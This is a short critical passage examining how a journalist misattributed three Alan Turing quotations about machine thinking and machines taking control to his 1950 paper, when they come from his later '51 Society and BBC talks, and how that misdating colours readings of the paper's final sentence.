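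The journalist introduces the 1950 paper as an argument that building a thinking machine was feasible and desirable, adds that Turing also saw how much success would change society, and then quotes him three times. In the first quotation, which the journalist says is from "the time", Turing says machine thinking would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". In the second, he asks "and then where should we be?" if machines think more intelligently than we do. In the third, he expects machines to take control. None of these quotations is in the 1950 paper. The first and third come from the '51 Society talk, and the second comes from the BBC talk.

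The article mentions neither talk, so a reader who wanted to find the quotations would look for them in the paper. One could defend the article's wording, since "at the time" could loosely include the following year. The journalist is more careful about Turing's attitude, adding "if indeed fear it was" after calling the idea of a machine takeover an old fear.

The article doesn't quote the closing sentence, but this misdating makes the sentence easier to misread. Anyone who thinks Turing predicted a machine takeover in the 1950 paper will naturally read its last sentence as a call to do something about the takeover.
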